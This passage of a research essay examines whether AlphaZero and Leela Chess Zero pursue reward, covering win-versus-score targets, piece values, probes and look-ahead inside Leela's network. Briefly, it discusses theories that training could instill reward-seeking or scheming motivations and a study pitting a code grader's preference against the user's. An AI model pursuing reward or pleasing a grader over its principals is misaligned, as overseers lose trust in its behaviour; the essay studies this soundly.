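In the opening, *f* is zero, so every difference in Q between two moves comes from the learned evaluator. Near the end of the game, *f* approaches 1 and the differences come mostly from actual game results. By the defenders' standard, then, whether AlphaZero pursues reward depends on the stage of the game.

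The critics can fairly reply that *V* comes from reward too, since training fits it to the results of past games. But that connection depends on the network's ability to generalize, which is in dispute. The training results themselves sometimes depend on the network. AlphaGo Zero resigned self-play games when the search's value fell below a threshold, so in those games its own estimate determined when it had lost.

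### Direct and amortised optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Beren Millidge, 2022) draws a distinction that makes the disagreement easier to state. A direct optimizer works out a solution for each situation it faces. An amortised optimizer learns from a collection of solved cases and then produces answers without solving each new case. Building the collection takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses.

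For choosing moves, we can write the difference like this:

$$\text{direct:}\quad a^*(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{R}(s,a)$$

$$\text{amortised:}\quad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_{s \in D} \ell\big(f_\phi(s),\, a^*(s)\big)$$

The direct optimizer estimates the reward R̂ that each action leads to and picks the action with the highest estimate. The amortised optimizer adjusts the weights φ of a network *f* until its outputs match the solutions for the states in a dataset *D*, with ℓ measuring the mismatch. In a new state *s*, it computes only f(s), without repeating the maximization that produced the solutions for the states in *D*.

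With more computing power, a direct optimizer gets closer to the best action, even if that action is unlike anything it has done before, while an amortised optimizer gets closer to the best prediction of the solutions in its dataset. Millidge therefore says that reward is the target of a direct optimizer, while an amortised one repeats and generalizes behaviour that led to reward in the past. He classes AlphaGo as a hybrid with direct optimization at its core. Its network gives the search a starting point and stands in for the parts of the tree the search doesn't reach.

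That fits AlphaZero well, but it doesn't settle what happens inside the network. Millidge allows that solving the problem may sometimes be the best way to reproduce the solutions, so an amortised network could come to contain a direct optimizer. He expects this to be hard for current networks, because they compute in a fixed number of steps and have no loops. Look-ahead inside the network of Leela Chess Zero is directly relevant to whether a network can learn to do this.

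The training algorithm doesn't settle the question either. In the earlier choice between A and B, the frozen network went on choosing B after the rewards were swapped. Suppose the network also receives its recent actions and rewards as input, and REINFORCE trains it on many episodes with random swaps. If the better action is rewarded 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, a failure of the usual action is four times as likely after a swap as before one. If the chance that a swap has just happened is 1%, four failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 256, from 1:99 to about 2.6:1, and it becomes better to switch. A network that learned this policy would respond to a change in reward with its weights frozen, though its training was entirely model-free. AlphaZero's policy network can't do this, because its input contains the board and some of the game's history but no record of rewards.

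### A value estimate that can correct itself

Turner credits Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, with noticing that even experts talk loosely as if reinforcement learning agents plan to maximize future reward. A planning agent can be divided into a world model, which predicts what actions lead to, a reward function, which scores what happens, and a learned value function, which guides choices. In AlphaZero, the rules of the game are the world model, the final result is the reward, and the network's value estimate is the value function. A sophisticated agent's world model might also include a description of its own reward function, but that wouldn't make the agent use it to guide choices, just as people can read about dopamine without making it their goal.

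On this account, the learned values can differ from the reward, but continued training tends to reduce the difference. If the value function overrates a plan, the agent tries it, gets less reward than predicted, and lowers its estimate. Even if AlphaZero learns early that losing the queen is bad, it can still discover good queen sacrifices later.

Correction can fail when an action is irreversible, though this isn't a problem in a game that starts afresh each time. It can also fail when an error keeps an agent away from the states that would correct it. This does happen in games, as in the corridor experiment by Willemsen and colleagues, where AlphaZero's value target led the program to avoid the best route. Correction also ends when training ends, so a finished network keeps its remaining errors.

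A related argument concerns an agent that has learned to seek raspberries and could also eat a blueberry, which brings more reward. If the agent can foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future, it might avoid the blueberry to keep getting raspberries. Critics find this odd, because an agent whose model can predict a large update has in effect predicted the large reward that causes it, and a planner would pursue that reward. One critic was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero that plans in a learned model, would eat the blueberry.

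This was only a bet, and the answer depends on what the model has learned. If the agent has never received reward for a blueberry, its reward predictor has to extrapolate from raspberries. If the plan stops before the agent eats anything, the choice depends on the value function, whose estimate may differ from the reward predictor's. The argument is strongest when the search can reach the reward and the model predicts it correctly, which is also when AlphaZero's search is most clearly directed at reward.

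### The search, the whole system and the network alone

Much of the dispute goes away once we ask separately about the search within one decision, the whole system including its training, and the policy network on its own. Suppose programmers reverse the scoring of Go, so that the player with fewer points wins, and change nothing else. The algorithm implies the following:

| | Opening | Last few moves |
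|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | Plays as before | Plays as before |
| Search with the frozen network | Plays almost as before, since its leaf evaluations are out of date | Adapts once enough simulations reach the end |
| Whole system with continued training | Adapts after its estimates of later positions have changed | Adapts first |

If a move that used to win had a leaf evaluation of 0.9 and now returns -1, its average turns negative only when *f*, the share of new results in that average, exceeds 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47%. Below that share, the search still rates the losing move as good.

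The critics' description is accurate for a search that reaches the end of the game, and roughly accurate for the whole system while it continues to train. It is least accurate for the network alone, where the word "cache" is misleading. An ordinary cache returns only stored results and indicates when it has none, but a policy network gives move probabilities for any position, including ones unlike anything the search examined, and its output doesn't show which of those probabilities are guesses.

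### What the ratings measure

The defenders' claim that the network is strong without search is correct. Silver and colleagues held a tournament in which the raw network of AlphaGo Zero simply played its most probable move:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
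| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The raw network was rated 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors. That gap predicts that the network would score about 37% against it. Adding search raises the network's rating by 2,130 points, which corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, though no one has played enough games to check this. The search had five seconds per move, compared with about 0.4 seconds for 1,600 simulations in the earlier self-play, so the rating reflects more search than the network trained on.

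The results are similar for KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in the same general way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates KataGo's network without search at about 2,738 on a scale of professional players' ratings, the level of a weak professional. Eight simulations per move add roughly 325 points, and 512 add roughly 1,762, enough to put the program well above the best human. Between those two settings, each doubling of the search adds about 240 points. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's play also gets considerably worse without search in small games with known solutions.

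Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The network's rating of 3,055 is 59% of the 5,185 it reaches with search, but that doesn't mean the network does 59% of the optimizing. Adding 1,000 to every rating would raise the figure to 66% without changing any predicted result. The 2,130-point difference shows how much search adds to this particular network, but not what the same search would achieve with a poor evaluator.

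The network and the search are also hard to separate. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tests AlphaZero's chess network with the policy alone, with the value estimate alone, and with the normal search of 400 simulations. The value-only player evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best, so it is already searching one move deep over learned estimates. The policy-only player doesn't search during the game, but its strength comes from searches done in training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns, however, that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's first preference may give the policy little new information.

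The larger limitation is that a rating measures success against certain opponents in the positions that come up. A network that compares chances of winning could have the same rating as one with many excellent habits.

### Policies that agree throughout training

As with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, two networks could match every search target in training and still pursue different things. One chess network might estimate which move is most likely to win, while another prefers to keep more material but has learned many exceptions for cases such as sacrifices, stalemates and blocked positions. If the exceptions cover every position in training, both networks have the same loss. They would first choose different moves in a position where the second network needs an exception it hasn't learned.

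The amount of training data limits how much a material-counting network could differ from a win-estimating one. AlphaZero's chess training drew about 2.9 billion positions across all its updates, so a kind of position that makes up one in 100,000 of them would come up about 29,000 times, giving training many chances to teach the exception. If the search picks one move in such a position, and the material-counting network gives that move a probability of 0.01 where the win-estimating network gives it 0.9, the material-counting network's loss is higher by 4.5 (the natural logarithm of 90). But averaged over all positions, the extra loss is only 0.000045, so a network with limited capacity could fail to learn the exception and still score very well. Training also puts no pressure on the network's choices in positions that self-play never reaches, and games between strong programs include few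 of the positions that arise only after several terrible moves.

Good performance in training can't settle which aim AlphaZero learned, because more than one aim can fit the same limited data. This is true of any learning from limited data, including trial and error, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero learned the wrong aim. The answer depends on which kinds of solution networks tend to learn.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats an AI's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which gain influence when the behaviour they cause leads training to reinforce them. Very different motivations can be reinforced equally well. An AI might seek reward itself, seek a long-term goal for which doing well in training is useful, or have a patchwork of motivations that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Behaviour alone doesn't determine which of these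 training produces, so other tendencies matter. A bias towards simplicity could favour one general motivation over a patchwork, while a bias towards fast computation could favour the patchwork. Varied training also makes a patchwork less favoured, because each new situation may need another patch, whereas a general motivation already covers it.

The theory assumes an idealized policy gradient, so it needs adjusting for AlphaZero, where training reinforces the policy network for agreeing with the search. Most of the theory's dramatic possibilities, such as scheming, also do not apply, because a network that starts from random weights and sees only boards has no information about training or deployment. It remains open whether the network learns one general computation or a patchwork, a question close to the choice between the carry-over and better-labels hypotheses. The variety of positions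 in chess and Go counts against a patchwork, but the need to answer in one quick pass favors shortcuts.

The two hypotheses also predict different patterns of mistakes. When playing without search, a network that has learned from the search to pursue winning should make scattered mistakes, while one that has learned a collection of proxies should make mistakes that cluster in positions where a particular proxy fails. In the second case, the leaf evaluations should carry those mistakes into the search, which should fix them only when its simulations get past the misjudged positions. KataGo's errors provide a test of this.

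A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that motives that produce identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour afterwards. It also concedes that the theory leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motives, a gap that matters more for language models than for a Go network.

Experimenters can tell such motives apart only in situations where the motives lead to different actions. OpenAI (2026) created situations like this for language models by training a model on invented documents. In these documents, the program grading the model's code rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the user or the company's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The model can't satisfy both, so its code is evidence of whose preference it follows. The equivalent in a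 board game is a position where winning requires one move and having more points or pieces requires another.

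## What AlphaZero programs count as good: wins, points and pieces

In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, but AlphaZero's value target records only who won, so a win by half a point and a win by fifty both count as 1. Strong programs trained on this target often give points away late in games they are winning. Critics of Turner's essay took this as a sign that the programs pursue the win itself.

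### Half a point or twenty

Suppose a program is ahead and must choose between two moves. The safe move wins 99% of the time, by half a point, and the greedy move wins 97% of the time, by twenty points. If either move fails, the program loses by ten points.

| | Safe move | Greedy move |
|---|---|---|
| Average result (win 1, loss -1) | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Average margin in points | 0.4 | 19.1 |

A program that maximizes the average result plays the safe move, giving up almost nineteen points on average to raise its chance of winning by two percentage points.

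This has only a mild effect on the policy network. If the network gives both moves a prior of 0.5 and *c* is 1, Grill and colleagues' formula gives a search target after 800 simulations of about 0.73 for the safe move and 0.27 for the greedy one. If both moves are certain to win, their averages are equal and the target repeats the priors, so training doesn't shift the network toward either the narrow win or the wide one.

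The same target leads a losing program to take risks. Suppose the final margin after a move follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi(\mu / \sigma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More uncertainty lowers this probability when μ is positive and raises it when μ is negative.

| | Steady move | Wild move |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | μ = -5, σ = 3: wins 5% | μ = -8, σ = 10: wins 21% |
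| Ahead | μ = 5, σ = 3: wins 95% | μ = 8, σ = 10: wins 79% |

In both rows, the move more likely to win has the worse average margin. The program's single aim of winning explains why it might look timid when ahead and reckless when behind.

Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022), in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, show that in games where chance affects the score, the best policy for winning treats uncertainty differently when ahead than when behind. Go involves no chance, but they argue that a program that can't calculate everything faces much the same uncertainty, because it can't determine how a complicated fight will end. They checked this on an AlphaZero-like program with a human expert.

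The 99% in the example is only the program's estimate. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, Spight, Novack and other players on a Go forum argued about whether giving up points is a mistake. Bill Spight's example was move 264 of AlphaGo's fifth game against Lee Sedol, where AlphaGo chose a play worth 1 point over one worth 1.25. It still won, but he thought the same choice could lose on a different board. David Wu, who posts as lightvector and later wrote KataGo, replied that Zen, an older program, had lost games this way. Zen would misjudge one part of the board, give away points elsewhere because it seemed to be winning easily, and then need those points when the misjudged part collapsed. Wu still thought programmers should fix the misjudgement rather than stop programs from giving up points, because the points matter only when the program is wrong that it can win without them.

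### Training on the score

In theory, a program could pursue points without losing more games, because a perfect player who always gets the best possible score also wins every game that can be won. But Go programmers believed that training on the score doesn't work. Pasqualini and colleagues tested this belief in an early version of their study. They trained Leela Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, on a 9×9 board to predict the final score difference instead of the winner. They compared it with SAI, which came from the same training pipeline but had the usual win-or-loss target.

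A strong amateur studied the score-trained program's games and found that it could not sacrifice points to improve its chances of winning. It also stayed about 1,500 Elo points behind SAI after 200,000 games of self-play, which implies fewer than one win in 5,000 games. The Elo gap is an estimate from chaining together 207 matches against SAI networks of various strengths. A larger network, introduced after 900,000 games, brought no real improvement.

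The change in style is more relevant to the program's aims than the loss of strength. The game and the general method stayed the same, and changing what the value estimate predicted was enough to change what the program would give up. We should expect this if the search selects for whatever its leaf evaluations measure. But the program was using search, so the result doesn't show how the policy network would choose alone.

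Pursuing points can also help a program win. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) tested two search programs without neural networks on Carcassonne, a board game in which players lay tiles for points. With 400 simulations per move, the program that maximized the score difference beat the one that maximized wins by 48 games to 2 when moving second and by 45 to 4 when moving first. One likely reason is that a score margin carries more information than a win or loss alone, which helps when there are few simulations. So a program might collect points because they are a good guide to winning, and we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether its designers rewarded points.

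### Adding points and speed to the target

KataGo combines the two targets. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, has the search maximize

$$u(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x) + c_{\text{score}} \, \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here *x* is the final margin, *b* is the width of the board, and *x*₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search. The weight was 0.5 at first and later 0.4. Turning a loss into a win adds 2 to the first term, while the score term can vary by at most 1, so winning still matters more than the margin. Because the curve is centred on the predicted margin, extra points still matter when the program is far ahead. Wu wanted the program to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap.

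In the earlier example, if the network predicts a ten-point win and the weight is 0.5, the safe move is worth about 0.83 and the greedy move about 1.08. KataGo would therefore play the greedy move, accepting a slightly higher risk of losing for nineteen more points. Its policy network trains on the visit counts from these searches, so it learns this preference too.

KataGo's network is also trained to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, which greatly speeds up learning. According to Wu, a network trained only on results gets no direct information about which part of the board was responsible for a loss, whereas the ownership target shows which stones it had wrongly predicted to be safe. A designer could keep both predictions while setting the score term's weight to zero.

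In chess, which has no margin of victory, the target similarly ignores how quickly a program wins. AlphaZero trains without discounting, so a win in forty moves is worth as much as a win in two. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), Dietrich Kappe told a user that Leela Chess Zero's endgame results were quite good but the aesthetics were not. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) introduced the moves-left head, an output that predicts how many moves remain, partly so that the search could take a shorter route to a win and do less "shuffling". Haque et al. (2021), in *Road to Perfection*, list the moves-left head among the features that the original AlphaZero lacked.

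The developers also planned to use the moves-left prediction while generating training games, hoping the network would learn to avoid shuffling even when the search no longer used the prediction. This was a small, deliberate attempt to distil a preference from the search into the policy, but they announced it before anyone had results.

A discount would be a simpler way to encourage speed, but it can also make the program give up a certain win for a faster, riskier one. With a discount of 1% per move, a certain win in forty moves is worth 0.99^40, or 0.67, while a 70% chance of winning in two moves, with a draw otherwise, is worth 0.7 × 0.99², or 0.69.

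### Queens that AlphaZero threw away

When several moves are certain to win, even a slight preference for points, pieces or speed should decide between them, so these ties are a sensitive test of what a program pursues besides winning. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues produced many such ties by accident in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). They trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants of chess and had each version play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move.

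One chess variant lets players capture their own pieces. AlphaZero did this in 52.5% of games, usually to remove a pawn that was in the way, but about 1% of the self-captures took its own queen. Most of these queen captures were unnecessary and came in positions it was already winning. In another variant, stalemating the opponent counts as a win, and AlphaZero often gave stalemate when checkmate was also available. In that variant, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate.

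A program with even a small independent preference for keeping its queen should not have given it up for nothing. But AlphaZero rarely captured its own queen, and Tomašev and colleagues don't report how often it could have done so safely but didn't. It also used search in all of these games, and search can show that the position is still winning without the queen.

### What a piece is worth

The same games provide piece values. Tomašev and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the result from the difference in the number of each type of piece:

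$$g_w(s) = \tanh(w^\top d)$$

Here *d* holds a constant and the five differences, and *w* holds the fitted weights. Dividing the weights by the weight of a pawn gives values on the scale chess players use.

| Rules | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate wins | 1 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can always move two squares | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
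| Pawns can also move sideways | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The classical values are close to the 3, 3, 5 and 9 that beginners learn. The other pieces lose value relative to pawns when pawns become more mobile, and the program's trades changed accordingly. When pawns could move sideways, it often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns.

The program seems to value pieces for their usefulness, but this evidence can't rule out that it learned to collect them as a proxy for winning. Each version trained from scratch under its own rules, so a network that had learned to collect pieces would also have learned new values for them. The fitted values would look much the same even for a perfect player, because extra pieces help to win. They measure how material correlated with results in the games, so we can infer little from them about why the program made its moves.

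### Material inside the network

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined the network without its search. The researchers saved copies of the network during a million training steps and fitted probes, which are simple linear formulas for predicting a chess concept from the network's internal activity. They tested the probes on positions from human games that they hadn't used for fitting. Many of the concept definitions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with a hand-written evaluation.

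They also fitted a formula like the one above to the network's value estimate instead of to game results. Material mattered first, from about 16,000 steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. The piece values approached the conventional ones after 128,000 steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, saw a similar order in games between the saved versions. The 16,000-step version lost games by giving up material in exchanges it misjudged. The 32,000-step version handled material well but underestimated the 64,000-step version's long-term sacrifices. The 128,000-step version sometimes accepted these sacrifices, defended and won.

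So the network first relied on a rough guide to winning and later learned when the guide fails. The carry-over and better-labels hypotheses both predict this.

Probes of the finished network give mixed evidence about how it uses material. Stockfish's material score, which includes adjustments for the position, is easiest to read in an early layer and becomes harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues think concepts that follow this pattern are probably intermediate steps that don't feed directly into the move or value outputs, though the network might also store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. But a plain count of the material difference becomes easier to read in later layers. The first result suggests that material is one input to a larger calculation, while the second is consistent with a more direct role.

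The researchers also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of the positions where it overrated White, White could capture Black's queen. The network's internal activity apparently reflected this capture before it happened, and not just the pieces currently on the board. Probes could also detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate, which the researchers took as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead.

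### Means or proxy

Material is a means if the network pursues pieces only as far as they help it win, and a proxy if it pursues them even when they don't. For AlphaZero with search, the evidence suggests that material is a means. It sacrifices pieces, sometimes gives up a queen it no longer needs, and according to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) puts less emphasis on material than human players do. For the network alone the question is open, because the probes show only correlations and the fitted piece values describe its value estimate rather than its choice of moves, and in CoinRun an agent's value estimate and its actions did not match.

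One could test the policy network without search on two sets of positions, using a different engine to match the sets for difficulty. In one set the only winning move gives up a piece, and in the other it captures a piece. If the network missed 30% of the winning moves in both sets, its mistakes would show no bias towards material. If it missed 45% of the sacrifices and 15% of the captures, one plausible explanation would be that it values material as a proxy for winning. But a network that estimates winning chances without search should also give sacrifices low probability, because most of them are bad.

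Testing positions where the extra piece is plainly useless, such as a rook permanently trapped behind its own pawns, would better distinguish the two explanations. A network that estimates wins should discount that rook, while one that counts material should keep protecting it even when that loses the game. Experimenters could also alter the internal activity that encodes material and see whether the chosen move changes even where material doesn't affect the result. McGrath and colleagues warn that this may put the network into a state that no real position produces and make its output incoherent.

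## Leela Chess Zero: look-ahead inside the policy network, and what overrides it

Probes of AlphaZero's network showed which chess concepts it represents, but not how those concepts lead to a move. That is easier to study in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, because its network is public and its internal activity lines up with the squares of the board. The version that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* is also a clean example of distillation, because it learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network and so had no influence on the search results it learned to reproduce.

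### One token per square

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, represents each token by a list of numbers called activations, and updates those numbers layer by layer. Each token in Leela is one of the 64 squares on the board, rather than a word or part of a word as in a language model.

Each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each square separately. The attention part has 24 heads, each of which computes a 64 × 64 table of weights that determine how much information each square takes from every other square.

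In its final step, the network scores a move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about future moves would also be stored on those moves' squares, which would tell them where to look. The network plays well enough to make looking worthwhile. A bot on the chess site Lichess that played without search, using a slightly smaller Leela policy network, reached a rating above 2,600, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

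Many moves don't require looking ahead, so the researchers searched for moves that probably do. They started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They discarded puzzles that a much weaker network could solve and, of the rest, kept those where Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its choice should depend on information stored at h4.

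### Evidence of look-ahead

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information at a given square. Researchers run the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one, for example with a pawn added. They then repeat the original run, but replace the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered position. A large change in the output means the square held information the network was using at that layer. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that spoiled the best move for Leela but barely changed the weaker network's output, so that a player using simple rules of thumb would mostly miss the difference.

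They measured the effect on the correct move's log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the move's probability. Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which reduces 50% to 37%. In the knight puzzle, the most important square was the altered one in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. Information about the future rook move apparently reaches the square of the knight move that prepares it.

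The researchers found one route for look-ahead information by zeroing a single attention weight in head 12 of layer 12, the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the correct move's log-odds by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

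Other heads have attention patterns that match the way knights, bishops or rooks move. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except to the square the rook came from. They did the same for knights and bishops. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use these heads to compute what a piece could do after a move that hasn't been played yet.

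Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It scores each square *y* by combining that square's activations with those of the first move's target square, *t*₁:

$$P(t_3 = y) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

The *h* terms are activations, and training fits *U*, *V* and *c*. The probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. So most of the accuracy comes from what the network learned rather than from the probe's training. The patching and ablation experiments suggest the network also uses this information.

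These results come from difficult puzzles that Leela solves confidently. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent replies by moving to the square the player has just moved to, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments also examine only one line of play, whereas a search compares several.

### Longer lines and alternatives

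*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's target square had a clear effect in many types of puzzle. The effect was small for the seventh move, and the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Seven moves ahead is therefore about the limit of what the network can represent, and it doesn't reach that limit reliably.

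How much a future move mattered depended strongly on the position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Future moves mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else, and least when the player recaptured on the square of the opponent's last move. The results were similar whether this pattern came at the start of a line or later, so the network seems to have learned a general mechanism rather than a separate one for each move number. In layer 12, head 12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and head 17 mattered more when it didn't.

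To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz needed positions in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and in which both lines were otherwise clear. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. A player that compares where two lines lead would behave this way, since spoiling one makes the other more attractive. The effects were modest, however, and some types of puzzle had only a few dozen examples.

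Lin, Jin and colleagues reached a compatible result by a different method in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They replaced the network's layers with sparse approximations whose parts people can interpret, and found that Leela reasons about moves in parallel. But Cruz warns that the patching and probing results can't show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that a certain arrangement around h4 makes a knight sacrifice on g6 work, without representing the moves in order.

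### Solutions that disappear

Jenner and colleagues included only puzzles that Leela solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) looks at puzzles it got wrong, using the logit lens, which shows which moves the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer. The researchers leave out everything the later layers would add and feed the result into the network's usual policy output.

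The intermediate policies can play chess, though the early ones play badly. In a tournament between them, the policy read after layer 5 was rated 993, the one after layer 10 was rated 1,082, and the one after layer 13 was rated 1,670. The full network was rated 2,268, so its last layer adds about 600 points.

But that layer also discards some correct answers. In one position, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, which gives up the queen and forces checkmate on the next move. The probabilities change like this:

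| Move | After layer 0 | After layer 11 | After layer 12 | After layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen captures on f1 | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

Sandmann and colleagues call such positions forgotten puzzles. Using the same kind of filtering as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so it could follow the winning line after it had begun.

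The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles. It usually starts with a check or a capture, and it ends in checkmate nearly half the time. In 68.3% of forgotten puzzles, the network instead prefers a quiet move, which is neither a check nor a capture.

Look-ahead still seems to work in forgotten puzzles, so its failure probably doesn't explain why the network gets them wrong. When the researchers repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on these puzzles, the results had the same form as before. Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the single weight in head 12 of layer 12 had a larger effect than zeroing all the others in 61.6% of puzzles. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, zeroing that weight cut the capture's probability from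 5.8% to 1.0%, so information about the checkmate was still supporting the move after the network had come to prefer others.

Look-ahead may not have produced every correct answer in the middle layers. The queen capture already had 45.7% after layer 0, where the network also favored other captures, which looks more like a crude bias toward captures than calculation. The jump from 60.3% to 88.3% at layer 12, where the head that carries look-ahead information operates, is stronger evidence of look-ahead.

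Sandmann and colleagues estimated how often look-ahead was necessary. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the network showed signs of look-ahead and still ranked the right move first after layer 13. Zeroing the one weight removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head raised this to 44.4%. Zeroing each head's most active other weight had this effect much less often. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. So look-ahead is intact in forgotten puzzles, but the experiments show for only some of them that the intermediate answer depended on it.

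### A preference for cautious chess

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the lost solutions to "safety priors". Safety here means cautious chess, such as protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats, not AI safety.

They measured caution with the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, the conventional engine that also supplied concepts for the AlphaZero probes. For a term *c*, such as king safety, a policy's preference is the average change in that term over the moves it might play:

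$$\sum_m \pi(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here *s* is the current position and *s*ₘ is the position after move *m*. On 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers leaned towards attacking the opponent's king and making threats. The late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the mistakes, the researchers used steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the network's activations while it runs. They found the direction *v* that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed every square's activations the opposite way after layer 13:

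$$h' = h - 0.5\,\bar{n}\,v$$

where *n̄* is the average size of the activations at that layer. They computed *v* from ordinary game positions and chose the strength and layer on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The same setting then recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that weren't in that set.

On the general set, steering raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%. It fixed 519 failures but caused 129 new ones, and random vectors helped much less. The 519 included 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, or roughly two fifths of the network's original failures.

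The 71.7% is good evidence that caution contributes to these mistakes, but it probably overstates how many caution fully explains. The winning move in a forgotten puzzle is nearly always a capture, check or sacrifice, so making the network more aggressive would help even if the original mistake had another cause. That may be why steering also solved so many puzzles for which no layer had the answer. The researchers tested a version of this objection by measuring how closely each Stockfish term tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that tracked them closely tended to steer better. But steering against the preference for reducing threats worked better than this relationship predicts, so it does more than favour certain types of move.

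### What training would have favoured

Leela's search almost always prefers the winning move in these positions, so the network is not copying it correctly when it favors the cautious move. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data. The search target put a mean of 93.1% of the visits on the winning move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. The network's own output gave it a median probability of only 15.9%.

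So the search target doesn't favour caution here, and neither does the reward, since the cautious move throws away a win. Leela's search also gives a small bonus to shorter wins, which would favour a quick checkmate.

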